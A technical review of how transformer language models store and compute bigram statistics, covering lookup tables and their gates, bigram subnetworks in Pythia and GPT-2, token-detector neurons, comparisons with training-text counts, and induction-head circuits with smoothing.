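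A table with many rows can still be made much smaller by storing each number in fewer bits. Han and colleagues compressed the numbers in DeepSeek's tables to about two bits each, which shrank the tables from 203 GB to 51 GB and lowered the PopQA score by only half a point. At about one bit per number, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.9 points. The loss was 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular, so heavy compression mainly damages rare facts.

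The gates also indicate rare facts. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at "The", where the rows for the last two tokens had been used about half a million times in the counting text. The gate is between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens in "Pianoplayers", whose rows had been used at most 15 times.

Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in English, Chinese and code. The rank correlation between a row's frequency and its gate was negative in every case, ranging from −0.02 to −0.63. It was usually strongest for two-token lookups and weakest for four-token ones. They also mention a small model trained on 82 million tokens in which the gates favoured frequent n-grams, though less so as training went on. The pattern may therefore depend on model size or the amount of training.

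The gate varies with context even for a single row. The row for "a good" had a mean squared gate 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A bigram table would give the same prediction after "good" in both contexts. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most common word pairs tend to have the smallest gates, so the model probably predicts what follows them mostly with its other weights.

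## Where trained language models keep their bigram predictions

The constructions so far show where a bigram table could fit. In a trained model, the table may be spread across several components, so inspecting one matrix at a time can miss it. Chang and Bergen searched all the layers at once for a bigram subnetwork, a subset of the weights that gives bigram predictions when the other weights in the layers are set to zero.

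### Finding the weights with a mask

Pythia 1B, the largest model they studied, has 805 million weights in its layers, far too many to test every subset. Chang and Bergen used continuous sparsification, a method that lets gradient descent choose the subset. The model's own weights stay frozen. Each weight gets a new number m, and the model multiplies the weight by

σ(m/T),

where σ is the logistic function and T is a temperature. This factor is the weight's mask value. Every m starts at 0, so every weight starts at half strength. Training then adjusts the m's to minimize

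cross-entropy with the bigram probabilities + λ × the average mask value.

The first term favors weights that help reproduce the bigram table. The second penalizes every weight kept, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

The temperature T falls by a factor of 1.001 at each step, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. If T starts at 1, an m of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51. After 5,000 steps, T is about 148 times lower, and the same m gives more than 0.999. Training usually took 5,000 to 10,000 steps, after which almost all weights had mask values close to 0 or 1.

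The mask did not cover the embeddings, the unembedding or the layer normalisation weights. These kept their trained values in every subnetwork.

### How small the subnetworks are

Chang and Bergen trained masks for GPT-2 and for Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They correlated each subnetwork's surprisal, the cross-entropy loss on a single token, with the bigram table's surprisal across a large sample of web text. In every model, the best subnetwork had a correlation above 0.95.

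| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork | Weights in the sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

The percentages are shares of the weights outside the embeddings. Correlations levelled off at roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size, so larger models need a much smaller share.

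Correlation is a lenient measure because doubling every surprisal would leave it unchanged, and because it depends only on the token that came next, not on the rest of the row. But the training loss penalizes a wrong scale, and Chang and Bergen report that cross-entropy gives similar patterns.

The figure of 10 million also excludes the roughly 200 million weights in Pythia 1B's embedding and unembedding matrices, all of which remain active. So 10 million is the number of weights needed in the layers, given trained embeddings, not the size of the whole bigram table.

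### Which layers hold the weights

The first feed-forward layer holds more of the subnetwork than any other part of the model. In Pythia, each block's attention heads and feed-forward layer read the same input in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding and can act as a pure lookup, like the layers described earlier. GPT-2's first feed-forward layer also receives the output of the first attention heads, but the subnetwork was still concentrated in that layer in a retrained copy of GPT-2 small.

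By the end of training, 17.9% of the subnetwork's weights in Pythia 1B were in attention layers, with 11.6% in value and output matrices and 6.3% in query and key matrices. A bigram prediction doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so it makes sense that the value and output matrices have the larger share. Chang and Bergen leave open whether those weights store part of the table, as in the OV construction, or only put the subnetwork's vectors into a form that later layers can use.

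The subnetwork also became less compact during training. In Pythia 1B, 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of about 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 after 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model adapts some of these weights for more nuanced predictions.

The first feed-forward layer also dominates when the mask is trained on a randomly initialised model, which has no learned bigram table to uncover. This weakens the evidence that trained models keep their bigram predictions in that layer. Chang and Bergen suspect that gradients are larger in early layers, which would favour those layers in both ordinary training and mask training. If so, the result partly reflects where a mask can most easily build a bigram predictor.

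### The turn from current token to next token

The vector in the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to represent a prediction by the end. Chang and Bergen used 128,000 tokens of text to measure how far each layer's vectors are from both. For each layer, they fitted one linear map back to the original embeddings and another forward to the final vectors, then calculated how much each map rotates its input.

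The angles of the map's eigenvalues give its rotation. A matrix that turns the plane by 60 degrees has complex eigenvalues at angles of plus and minus 60 degrees, while one that only stretches the plane has eigenvalues at angle 0. Chang and Bergen took the median angle over all the eigenvalues and ignored the stretching.

In GPT-2 large, the first of 36 layers makes a large part of the change from the embeddings to the final vectors. It reduces the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees and increases the rotation needed to get back to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees.

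The bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn, most clearly in Pythia 160M, where the rotation to the final vectors falls from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees in the first layer. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model show a much smaller effect. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork's turn is weaker than the full model's.

The subnetwork turns the vectors in the first layer, as the full model does. Only the layer is informative, since any subnetwork that predicts bigrams has to turn the vectors somewhere to output a prediction. But given the result for random models, mask training might favor the first layer anyway.

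### What happens when the subnetwork is removed

Chang and Bergen also deleted the bigram subnetwork and kept the rest of the model. The loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens rose drastically. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size, distributed the same way across the parts of the model, had almost no effect.

When given the start of a sentence, GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork produced only line breaks. With a random subnetwork deleted instead, it wrote a fluent passage about the right to be forgotten. The bigram subnetwork alone produced strings of common word pairs, such as "the best way to the best possible".

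As a second comparison, they trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of the bigram table. When these masks could keep only a few weights, their predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's, so bigrams seem to use a small number of weights efficiently. In Pythia 1B, such a mask kept 0.93% of the weights but included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Deleting these weights did about as much damage as deleting the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less.

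These experiments are good evidence that the bigram subnetwork contains important weights, but they don't show that its importance comes from bigrams. If deletion had removed only the bigram predictions, the model should still have been able to use the wider context, for example by copying a name from earlier in the text. Instead it failed almost completely. This may be because all the later layers depend on the first layer's output, so damaging it disrupts them too. The random control also doesn't match the deleted weights in magnitude. A trained mask may select unusually large weights, and deleting those could be harmful whatever they do.

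### How much the embeddings contribute

The most serious challenge to the search comes from Chang and Bergen's own appendix. They repeated the search in models with random weights, and again in models with random layers but trained embeddings and unembeddings. The table below gives the correlations with bigram surprisals, where GPT-2 small is the retrained copy.

| What the model contains | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
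|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, with a mask | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random layers and trained embeddings, with a mask | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| All weights random, with a mask | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Trained embeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, random layers do almost as well as trained ones. This is possible because training a mask is itself a form of learning. A mask that selects 1.4 million of 805 million weights can encode up to about 1.8 megabytes, nearly 20 times the 98 kilobytes needed to list one successor for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

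The last row helps explain why the layers have so little left to do. For two of the three models, a single matrix between the embedding and the unembedding is enough for a correlation above 0.9. This is the single-matrix associative memory from the feed-forward section, but with trained embeddings instead of random ones. In Pythia 1B the matrix has 4.2 million entries (2,048 by 2,048), more than the sparse subnetwork but fewer than the 10 million at which correlations level off. The embeddings evidently already contain much of the bigram information, and the layers have to convert it into a form the unembedding can use.

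Chang and Bergen acknowledge that they can find these subnetworks in large part because the embeddings are trained. They defend their finding by arguing that correlations are lower in fully random models, that the subnetworks reproduce the turn in the first layer, and that deleting them ruins the model. The first argument is weak because adding trained embeddings to random layers closes nearly all of the gap in correlation. The deletion results are much stronger evidence because they come from the trained model.

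The comparison in the table used no sparsity penalty, and masks trained without one keep about half of a model's weights. It therefore doesn't show whether 1.4 million random weights could do what 1.4 million trained ones do in Pythia 1B. The most useful next experiment would be to run the sparse search on random layers with trained embeddings. If the search couldn't find a similarly small set of weights that worked as well, that would show that training had concentrated bigram information in a few of the layers' weights.

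### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Chang and Bergen describe the bigram subnetworks as both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions. The subnetwork is sufficient for bigram predictions, since it produces them with the other masked weights set to zero, whereas it is necessary for reasonable predictions of any kind, since the model fails without it. Neither result shows that the full model uses these weights to make bigram predictions.

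They also say the subnetworks may not be complete, because other weights might be able to produce the same predictions.

Setting all the other weights to zero at once is also a fairly weak test because it can miss components that cancel each other out, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) explains. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but deleting either one alone changes the prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore require a set of important components to give the right output alongside any combination of the others. That test can't be applied unchanged to bigrams, because restoring the rest of the model is supposed to change the predictions. But the example shows why a subnetwork that works alone may behave differently inside the full model.

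Chang and Bergen don't claim that the model makes a bigram prediction in an early layer and then revises it. Researchers usually look for such intermediate predictions by applying the unembedding to an early layer's vectors, either directly or after a fitted linear map. The direct method is unreliable in early layers and misses too much. The fitted map finds too much, since it can extract bigram predictions from the embeddings before any layer has run.

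### Comparing the direct path with the training text

The "trained embeddings alone" row of the table gives results for the direct path, W_U W_E, with layer normalisation still in place. Its correlations of 0.31 to 0.68 are far below those of the subnetworks, so these models don't keep a usable bigram table in their embeddings and unembeddings alone. Even these correlations may be partly due to token frequency, because a model based only on how common each token is would also assign "the" a higher probability than "Knesset".

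*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's embedding with its unembedding in several untied models and finds the two largely at right angles. The direct path in these models therefore does little to predict that the current token will repeat. The comparison covers only the diagonal of W_U W_E, so bigram information could still be in the other entries.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. The model has no layer normalisation, so its direct path is exactly a fixed table of logits. The largest entry for the token "IN" is for "utions" as the next token, but that pair never occurs in the training text.

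Such entries are a consequence of compressing 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions. An error of this kind costs little if other components keep that token's probability low. Turner and colleagues measure an entry's effect on the output with the formula

½ w² × the average of p(1 − p),

where w is the entry and p is the probability that the full model gives the favored token. The average runs over the whole text and counts positions with a different current token as zero. Suppose two successors of the same token have entries of 3 and 1, but probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.2. The smaller entry then has about 180 times the effect of the larger one.

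The top entries for "IN" under this ranking were plausible capitalised continuations, led by "T" and then "E". The effect of "utions" was about a thousand times smaller than the effects of these leading entries. So the direct path contains bigram information, but its largest entries can be misleading. Comparing differences within a row, as advised earlier, isn't enough, because "utions" had the highest logit in its row.

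Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, find a much closer match under simpler conditions. They use one-hot embeddings, so the output matrix has room for every pair of tokens. If all the weights start at zero, the first predictions are uniform, and the first training step changes the entry for token j after token i in proportion to

P(i) × (P(j|i) − 1/V),

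where P(i) is how often token i occurs. In text generated from the three-token table, A has a frequency of about 0.32, so its row moves in the direction (−0.075, 0.117, −0.043). B gets the largest increase, as it should. At this stage, though, the entries are proportional to probabilities rather than their logarithms, and common tokens have larger rows than rare ones.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on simple children's stories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the output matrix and this formula never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words, so the match describes a model at an early stage of learning.

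They could make only an indirect comparison in Pythia 1.4B, which has compressed embeddings and feed-forward layers. They checked whether the relationships between tokens in the model's vectors matched their formulas' predictions. The match was strong early in training and later weakened, starting in the early layers. Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output made little difference except in the first layer, which was also important in the mask experiments. But the formula for this test combined bigrams with longer-range word associations, so the test gives little evidence about bigrams alone.

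### Neurons that respond to particular tokens

Some trained models contain neurons much like those in the one-neuron-per-token construction. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found them in OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023).

A neuron was classed as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually forms of the same word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 detectors, all in the first half of its layers. Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. No single layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not.

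Voita and colleagues multiplied these neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix to see what they contribute. The neuron for "weather" raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", and one for "school" raises that of "district", all plausible entries in a bigram table. Geva and colleagues had earlier found almost no match between lower-layer neurons and the next word, but they sampled neurons of every kind and checked only each neuron's top prediction.

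More than 80% of the detectors also lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model deleting information about the current token. OPT uses weight tying, which makes the direct path tend to repeat the current token, so these neurons may specifically be cancelling that tendency.

The detectors cannot be the whole bigram table, since they leave about four fifths of the vocabulary uncovered and smaller models have fewer of them. Voita and colleagues also didn't delete the detectors to see which predictions changed. Their results agree with the mask experiments that bigram-like information is in early feed-forward layers, but in OPT it is spread over many layers, while the Pythia and GPT-2 subnetworks rely most on the first. Both findings may be right, because the models differ in design and, at the top end, by a factor of more than 60 in size.

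### How closely the full model matches the training counts

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the finished model's output with counts from its training text, whereas the experiments above look for bigram information inside the model. The empirical distribution for a string of tokens gives the fraction of the string's occurrences that are followed by each possible next token. For a single token, this distribution is a row of the bigram table.

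Izzo tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each token. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. For example, the distance between (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) is 0.2.

For 20% of the test strings, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement between the models and the counts. These closest matches were mostly long, often-repeated strings with one possible continuation, such as templates and standard pieces of code. Izzo sampled strings of 1 to 64 tokens across a wide range of frequencies, because almost every long string in a random sample would occur only once. The 20% figure therefore may not hold for ordinary text.

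For single-token contexts, by contrast, the distances were typically moderate, neither near 0 nor near 1, and in the larger models they improved only somewhat during training. Izzo's explanation is that these contexts contribute little to the loss. Pythia's training sequences are 2,048 tokens long, and only the first prediction in each has a single token of context. Such predictions make up 0.05% of the total, or about 146 million over all of training. At every other position, the model has more context and can usually predict better than it would from bigram statistics alone.

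Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model did worst where many different tokens could come next. The rank correlation between the entropy of the empirical distribution and the distance was 0.81. Bigram rows for common tokens such as "the" combine high frequency with high entropy, so they look especially difficult. Among frequent strings with many possible continuations, longer ones had smaller distances.

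The softmax bottleneck doesn't seem to be the cause. Izzo gave each of the roughly 84,000 test strings its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and trained these vectors together with an unembedding matrix to match the counts. This zero-layer model, with whole strings in place of tokens, came much closer to the counts than any Pythia model, including the 12-billion-parameter one.

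The comparison favors the fitted vectors because they were fitted only to the test strings, while Pythia was trained on about 300 billion predictions. Each string also has its own fitted vector, whereas Pythia has to compute its final vector from the text. This second advantage matters less for single tokens, since a model could in principle store a vector for each one. Izzo doesn't know whether such a close fit would still be possible with many more strings.

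## How induction heads build a table from the prompt

To predict "Quorle" after "Tamsin", a model has to count pairs of tokens in the prompt. The count-weighted attention described earlier counts only single tokens, because a first-layer head can read the token at each position but not the token before it.

Two attention layers can build a bigram table from the prompt. In the first, a previous-token head copies each token into the next position's residual stream. In the second, an induction head compares the current token with these copies and returns the tokens at the matching positions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the induction head builds its keys from another head's output.

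### The circuit with one-hot vectors

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, write out the circuit for a residual stream of 3V numbers, divided into three slots of V numbers each. The first slot holds the position's own token, the second holds the previous token, and the third holds the prediction. The embedding fills only the first slot.

The previous-token head ignores what the tokens are. It gives a very high score to the position one step back and 0 to every other position, so nearly all its weight goes one step back. Its OV matrix copies the first slot into the second:

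W_OV = 
(0, 0, 0)
(I, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0)

Each entry is a V by V block, and I is the identity matrix. The induction head's QK matrix compares the current position's first slot with every position's second slot:

W_QK = β√d_h × 
(0, I, 0)
(0, 0, 0)
(0, 0, 0)

After division by √d_h, the score is β if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The induction head's OV matrix has a single I, in the bottom left corner, so it copies the first slot of each attended position into the third slot of the current one. The unembedding, (0, 0, I), reads the third slot.

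In the prompt A B A C A B A, the current token is the final A:

| Position | Token | Copy of the previous token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | A | β |
| 3 | A | B | 0 |
| 4 | C | A | β |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |
| 6 | B | A | β |
| 7 | A | B | 0 |

If β is large, positions 2, 4 and 6 each get a third of the weight. The average of their one-hot vectors is (0, 0.67, 0.33), which is row A of the prompt table. Because the softmax gives equal scores equal weight, each entry in the average is the fraction of times that token followed A. At each position, the head computes only the current token's row, never the whole table.

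Nothing comes before position 1, so the previous-token head can attend only to position 1 itself and copies A into the second slot, which then looks like a match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) excludes this position with a large negative score. Without this exclusion, the prediction would be (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

The outputs are probabilities, so a model with a final softmax still has to take their logarithms or scale them up, as in the earlier QK construction.

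*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers, are enough to implement an induction head. In this construction too, the first layer needs only position information and the second needs only token content.

### Copying one continuation or counting them all

Researchers use the term "induction head" for several similar computations, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that each variant needs a slightly different solution. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as returning the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Edelman and colleagues use "statistical induction head" for a head that uses every earlier occurrence to give next-token probabilities.

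In the earlier prompt A C A C A B A, a head that copies the latest continuation of A predicts B, while a statistical induction head favours C, which has followed A more often. The two methods give the same answer in the task that Bietti and colleagues designed, because a trigger token in that task has the same successor throughout a text.

The circuit above counts all continuations by default. To favour the latest one, the induction head has to score positions by recency as well. If each step back lowers the score by 1, the three matches in A C A C A B A get weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so B's probability rises to 0.87. A steeper penalty would bring the head closer to copying a single token.

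### Why the circuit stores no transition probabilities

A QK matrix that stores a bigram table needs a separate score for every pair of tokens. The induction head's QK matrix contains only an identity matrix and the number β. It doesn't link A to B, so the same weights give a different row A for each prompt.

Elhage and colleagues tested trained induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such text, but the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

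D'Angelo and colleagues explain why training can lead to an identity match. Suppose relabelling the tokens would leave the training distribution unchanged, and the initial weights have the same symmetry, for example because they are all zero. Idealised gradient descent then preserves this symmetry. A V by V matrix that stays the same under every relabelling must have one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. The off-diagonal value adds the same amount to every candidate's score, which the softmax cancels, leaving a multiple of the identity.

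Natural language lacks this symmetry, and a trained head may match some tokens better than others. When Bietti and colleagues always used the same few triggers, the induction head responded only to those. Its weights stored which tokens to look up, but not what followed them.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reduce the trained circuit to two main numbers, β and δ. δ is the extra score that the previous-token head gives to the position one step back. Both numbers have to grow with the length of the prompt. At δ = 3, the previous token gets 80% of the head's attention weight at position 6 but only 2% at position 1,000. Reaching 90% at position 1,000 requires a δ of about 9.1.

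The same study also found that some models adapt to a prompt without building a table from it. These models were trained on text generated from a limited set of bigram tables, which they stored in their weights. The second attention layer averaged information about neighbouring pairs over the whole prompt to identify which table had generated it, and a feed-forward layer then produced that table's prediction. When the researchers replaced this average with one from a text generated by another table, the model switched to the other table's predictions.

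### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

With only three observations, exact counting gives A no chance of following A, which is overconfident. If every possible row of the table was equally likely beforehand, Edelman and colleagues' formula for the best estimate is

(count of the pair + 1) / (count of the current token's successors + V).

This gives (0.17, 0.5, 0.33) instead of (0, 0.67, 0.33). Builders of older n-gram models called such corrections smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the induction circuit can smooth its counts in two ways, by keeping β finite and by attending to the beginning-of-sequence token that marks the start of every text.

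For bigrams, their estimate of the probability of token m is

(e^κ/V + e^β × matches(m) + non-matches(m)) / (e^κ + e^β × matches + non-matches).

Here matches(m) is the number of positions that hold m right after an earlier copy of the current token, and non-matches(m) is the number of other positions that hold m. Written without (m), matches and non-matches are totals over all tokens. κ is the beginning-of-sequence token's score, and without that token the formula has no e^κ terms.

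Suppose e^β is 9, so that a match counts nine times as much as a non-match. In the prompt A B A C A B A, the matches are two Bs and one C, and the non-matches are three As:

| Next token | Weight from matches | Weight from non-matches | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| B | 18 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0.3 |

This is the same as mixing the exact bigram row with the plain token frequencies at positions 2 to 7, which are (0.5, 0.33, 0.17). A mixture of 80% bigram row and 20% frequencies gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

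Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, also mixes predictions from shorter and longer contexts, but in the same proportions for every text. In the induction circuit, the proportions depend on how many matches the prompt contains. With one match among six positions, the bigram row's share would fall from 80% to 57%. With no matches, it would be zero, leaving only the token frequencies. Katz back-off, another classical method, similarly uses a shorter context when the longer one has no data.

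The beginning-of-sequence token adds pseudo-counts, which are counts not based on observations. D'Angelo and colleagues give this token a vector with 1/V in every entry, so attention to it raises every token's weight equally. If e^κ is 3, each of the three tokens gains a weight of 1. The weights become 4, 19 and 10, which gives probabilities of about 0.12, 0.58 and 0.30.

One such pseudo-count weighs as much as one non-match, or a ninth of a match. In the add-one formula, each pseudo-count weighs as much as a full match. The circuit reproduces that formula if κ = β + log V and β is very large.

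Pseudo-counts have an advantage in long prompts. Their total weight stays fixed while observations accumulate, so their influence fades. Non-matches keep accumulating along with matches, so their influence does not fade if β is fixed. To approximate add-one smoothing with non-matches alone, D'Angelo and colleagues derive

e^β ≈ 1 + (T − 2)/V,

where T is the length of the prompt. With five possible tokens, a match should therefore count about 13 times as much as a non-match in a 64-token prompt, and about 200 times as much in a 1,000-token prompt.

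The heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special first token when they found no match. That token's value vector was small, so the heads added almost nothing to the prediction instead of spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary.

### Trained models against classical smoothing

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether transformers learn these forms of smoothing during training. Their texts had a vocabulary of five tokens, and each token depended on the previous two. They compared the hand-built circuit with trained transformers, including a standard two-layer model with 64 dimensions, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. For each one, they measured the KL divergence of its predictions from the true next-token probabilities.

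In one task, each two-token context had its own independently drawn next-token distribution, so add-one smoothing was the best possible method. In short texts, the hand-built circuit with a very large β did as badly as unsmoothed counting. Adjusting β to the length of the text brought the circuit close to the best possible result, and adding a beginning-of-sequence token did so even at a large β. Trained models also came close, with and without the token. Their attention patterns matched the theory. Without the token, attention spread over partial matches, and with it, attention concentrated on exact matches and the token itself.

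In the other task, contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar next-token distributions, so evidence from those contexts could help predict what follows a rare two-token context. Trained models clearly beat add-constant smoothing, whatever constant it used. The hand-built circuit performed as well as the trained models with only two trainable numbers, β₁ for a match on the most recent token and β₂ for a match on the one before it. Training made β₁ larger than β₂, which makes sense because the most recent token was more informative.

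The second result is less impressive than it may sound, because add-constant smoothing cannot use evidence from other contexts. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing can, so it would have been a stronger baseline. The best possible predictor for this task also has no simple formula, so it is hard to say how much better the models could have done. But the first task has a known optimum, and the trained models nearly reached it.

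### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head computes each position's key from that position's own token and place in the text. The key at position 2 of the example can encode "B at position 2" but not "B after A". Sanford and colleagues turn this limitation into a theorem. They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the induction task for prompts of n tokens only if

heads × width × bits of precision

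grows at least in proportion to n, even with just three different tokens. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits proportional to log n.

In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Bob knows its place in the list but cannot tell Alice, so she must send at least k bits to be sure that he can work out the answer.

Together they can write the problem as a prompt. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the prompt is

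0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

Alice's bits are in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The final question mark is the current token, so a model that solves the induction task returns the third bit, 1.

A small one-layer model that solved the task would let Alice send too short a message. Each head's output is a weighted average over positions, and the weights and values at Alice's positions do not depend on where Bob put his question mark. For each head, Alice can therefore send only her part of the weighted sum and its total weight. Bob adds his own part, runs the rest of the model and reads the answer. The length of Alice's message is proportional to heads × width × precision, so this product cannot be much smaller than k.

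This shortcut fails with two layers because the first layer copies Bob's question mark into the position of the bit that follows it. Alice can then no longer add up her part without knowing Bob's choice.

The theorem describes how requirements grow and does not rule out every one-layer model of practical size. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product is about 147,000, while the longest prompt is 1,024 tokens. A single layer of that size might therefore solve the task in principle.

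To see whether small models learn such a solution, Bietti and colleagues trained them on texts of 256 tokens. When a trigger reappeared, two-layer models predicted the next token with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were fixed and 95% if they varied. One-layer models reached only about 55%.

### When one layer can do the lookup

The first layer is needed only to put information about a token and its predecessor at the same position. If the input already puts them together, one layer is enough. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, study a task in which the input lists key-value pairs with no repeated keys, followed by a key whose value the model must return.

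When each key-value pair occupies one position, a single head with an embedding dimension of 4 can find the value for any vocabulary size. The construction places all tokens around a circle, like the two-dimensional unembedding described earlier. Two of the four dimensions encode the key, and the other two encode the value. The head compares keys by their dot product, which is highest when they are identical, and copies the value at the position it attends to.

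But, as before, neighbouring tokens have almost identical coordinates. With 1,000 tokens, the correct key's score exceeds the nearest wrong key's by only 0.00001, so the model would have to multiply its scores by about 220,000 to give the correct key nine times as much weight as that wrong one. Adding a second pair of coordinates, in which the tokens go around the circle 88 times, increases the margin to 0.0077 and reduces the required multiplier to about 285.

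The one-layer requirement is much higher when keys and values occupy separate positions. Hampe and colleagues adapt Sanford and colleagues' argument to prove that heads × width × precision must be at least ⅓ V log V for the model to handle every dictionary. They also give a one-layer construction that matches this growth rate. It copies the whole input into one very wide vector, and feed-forward layers then do the lookup. Two attention layers need only seven dimensions and a number of bits proportional to log V.

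The training experiments showed the same contrast. With 100 pairs, 1,000 possible tokens and each pair sharing a position, ordinary one-layer models with 16 or 32 dimensions learned the task almost perfectly. When keys and values were in separate positions, accuracy stayed below 1%. With 10 pairs and 20 possible tokens, accuracy with separate positions was still only about 22%, while picking one of the listed values at random would score roughly 10%. Models with four dimensions failed even when each pair shared a position, although the theorem proves that suitable weights exist.

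### Extending the match to longer contexts

To match the last k tokens instead of one, the circuit must collect k previous tokens at each position. D'Angelo and colleagues use a separate first-layer head for each of these tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any k. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers.

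Their first head attends to the previous k tokens with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, from newest to oldest, so its output preserves the order of the tokens. For k = 2, the C at position 4 of A B A C A B A follows B and then A, so its vector is proportional to 3A + 9B, or (3, 9, 0). If C followed A and then B, its vector would be proportional to (9, 3, 0).

The current position needs a similar vector for the last two tokens of the prompt, B and A, which should be A + 3B, or (1, 3, 0). The first head has instead written 9A + 3B, for the two tokens before the current one. The feed-forward layer between the attention layers makes the correction. It subtracts the oldest token's term, 9A, and adds the current token, A:

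(9, 3, 0) − (9, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 3, 0).

The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the first head's weight, so a nonlinear layer can identify it with a threshold that removes all the other tokens.

The second head scores positions by cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (3, 9, 0) point in the same direction, so position 4 scores 1. Position 6, where B follows C and A, scores 0.1, and the highest score among the other positions with two predecessors is 0.6. If the model multiplies the scores by a large enough number, it predicts C. The bigram circuit predicts B for the same prompt because it does not use the token before A.

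Telling contexts apart requires much more precision as their length, k, grows. If two contexts of five different tokens differ only in the most recent one, their cosine similarity is about 0.9999, because that token has the smallest weight. A mismatch in the most recent token is therefore the hardest to detect, although in D'Angelo and colleagues' second task that token should have had the most weight. Still, when Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer, one-head model on texts where three tokens mattered, its first head learned to give increasing weight to the last three tokens and none to older ones, as in the construction.

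### What the matching and copying matrices cost

With one-hot vectors, the bigram circuit needs a width of 3V, which is 150,771 for GPT-2's vocabulary. Ekbote and colleagues' construction has a width of 6V + 3 for every k. The table below applies their parameter-count formulas for each construction to Bietti and colleagues' 65-character vocabulary with texts of 256 tokens, and to GPT-2's vocabulary with texts of 1,024 tokens. The compressed version has a width of 128 for the 65-character vocabulary and 768 for GPT-2's.

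| Construction | 65 characters | GPT-2's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot bigram circuit (Edelman and colleagues) | 139,000 | 53 billion |
| One-hot circuit for any context length (Ekbote and colleagues) | 1.5 million | 834 billion |
| Compressed bigram circuit (Bietti and colleagues) | 189,000 | 45 million |

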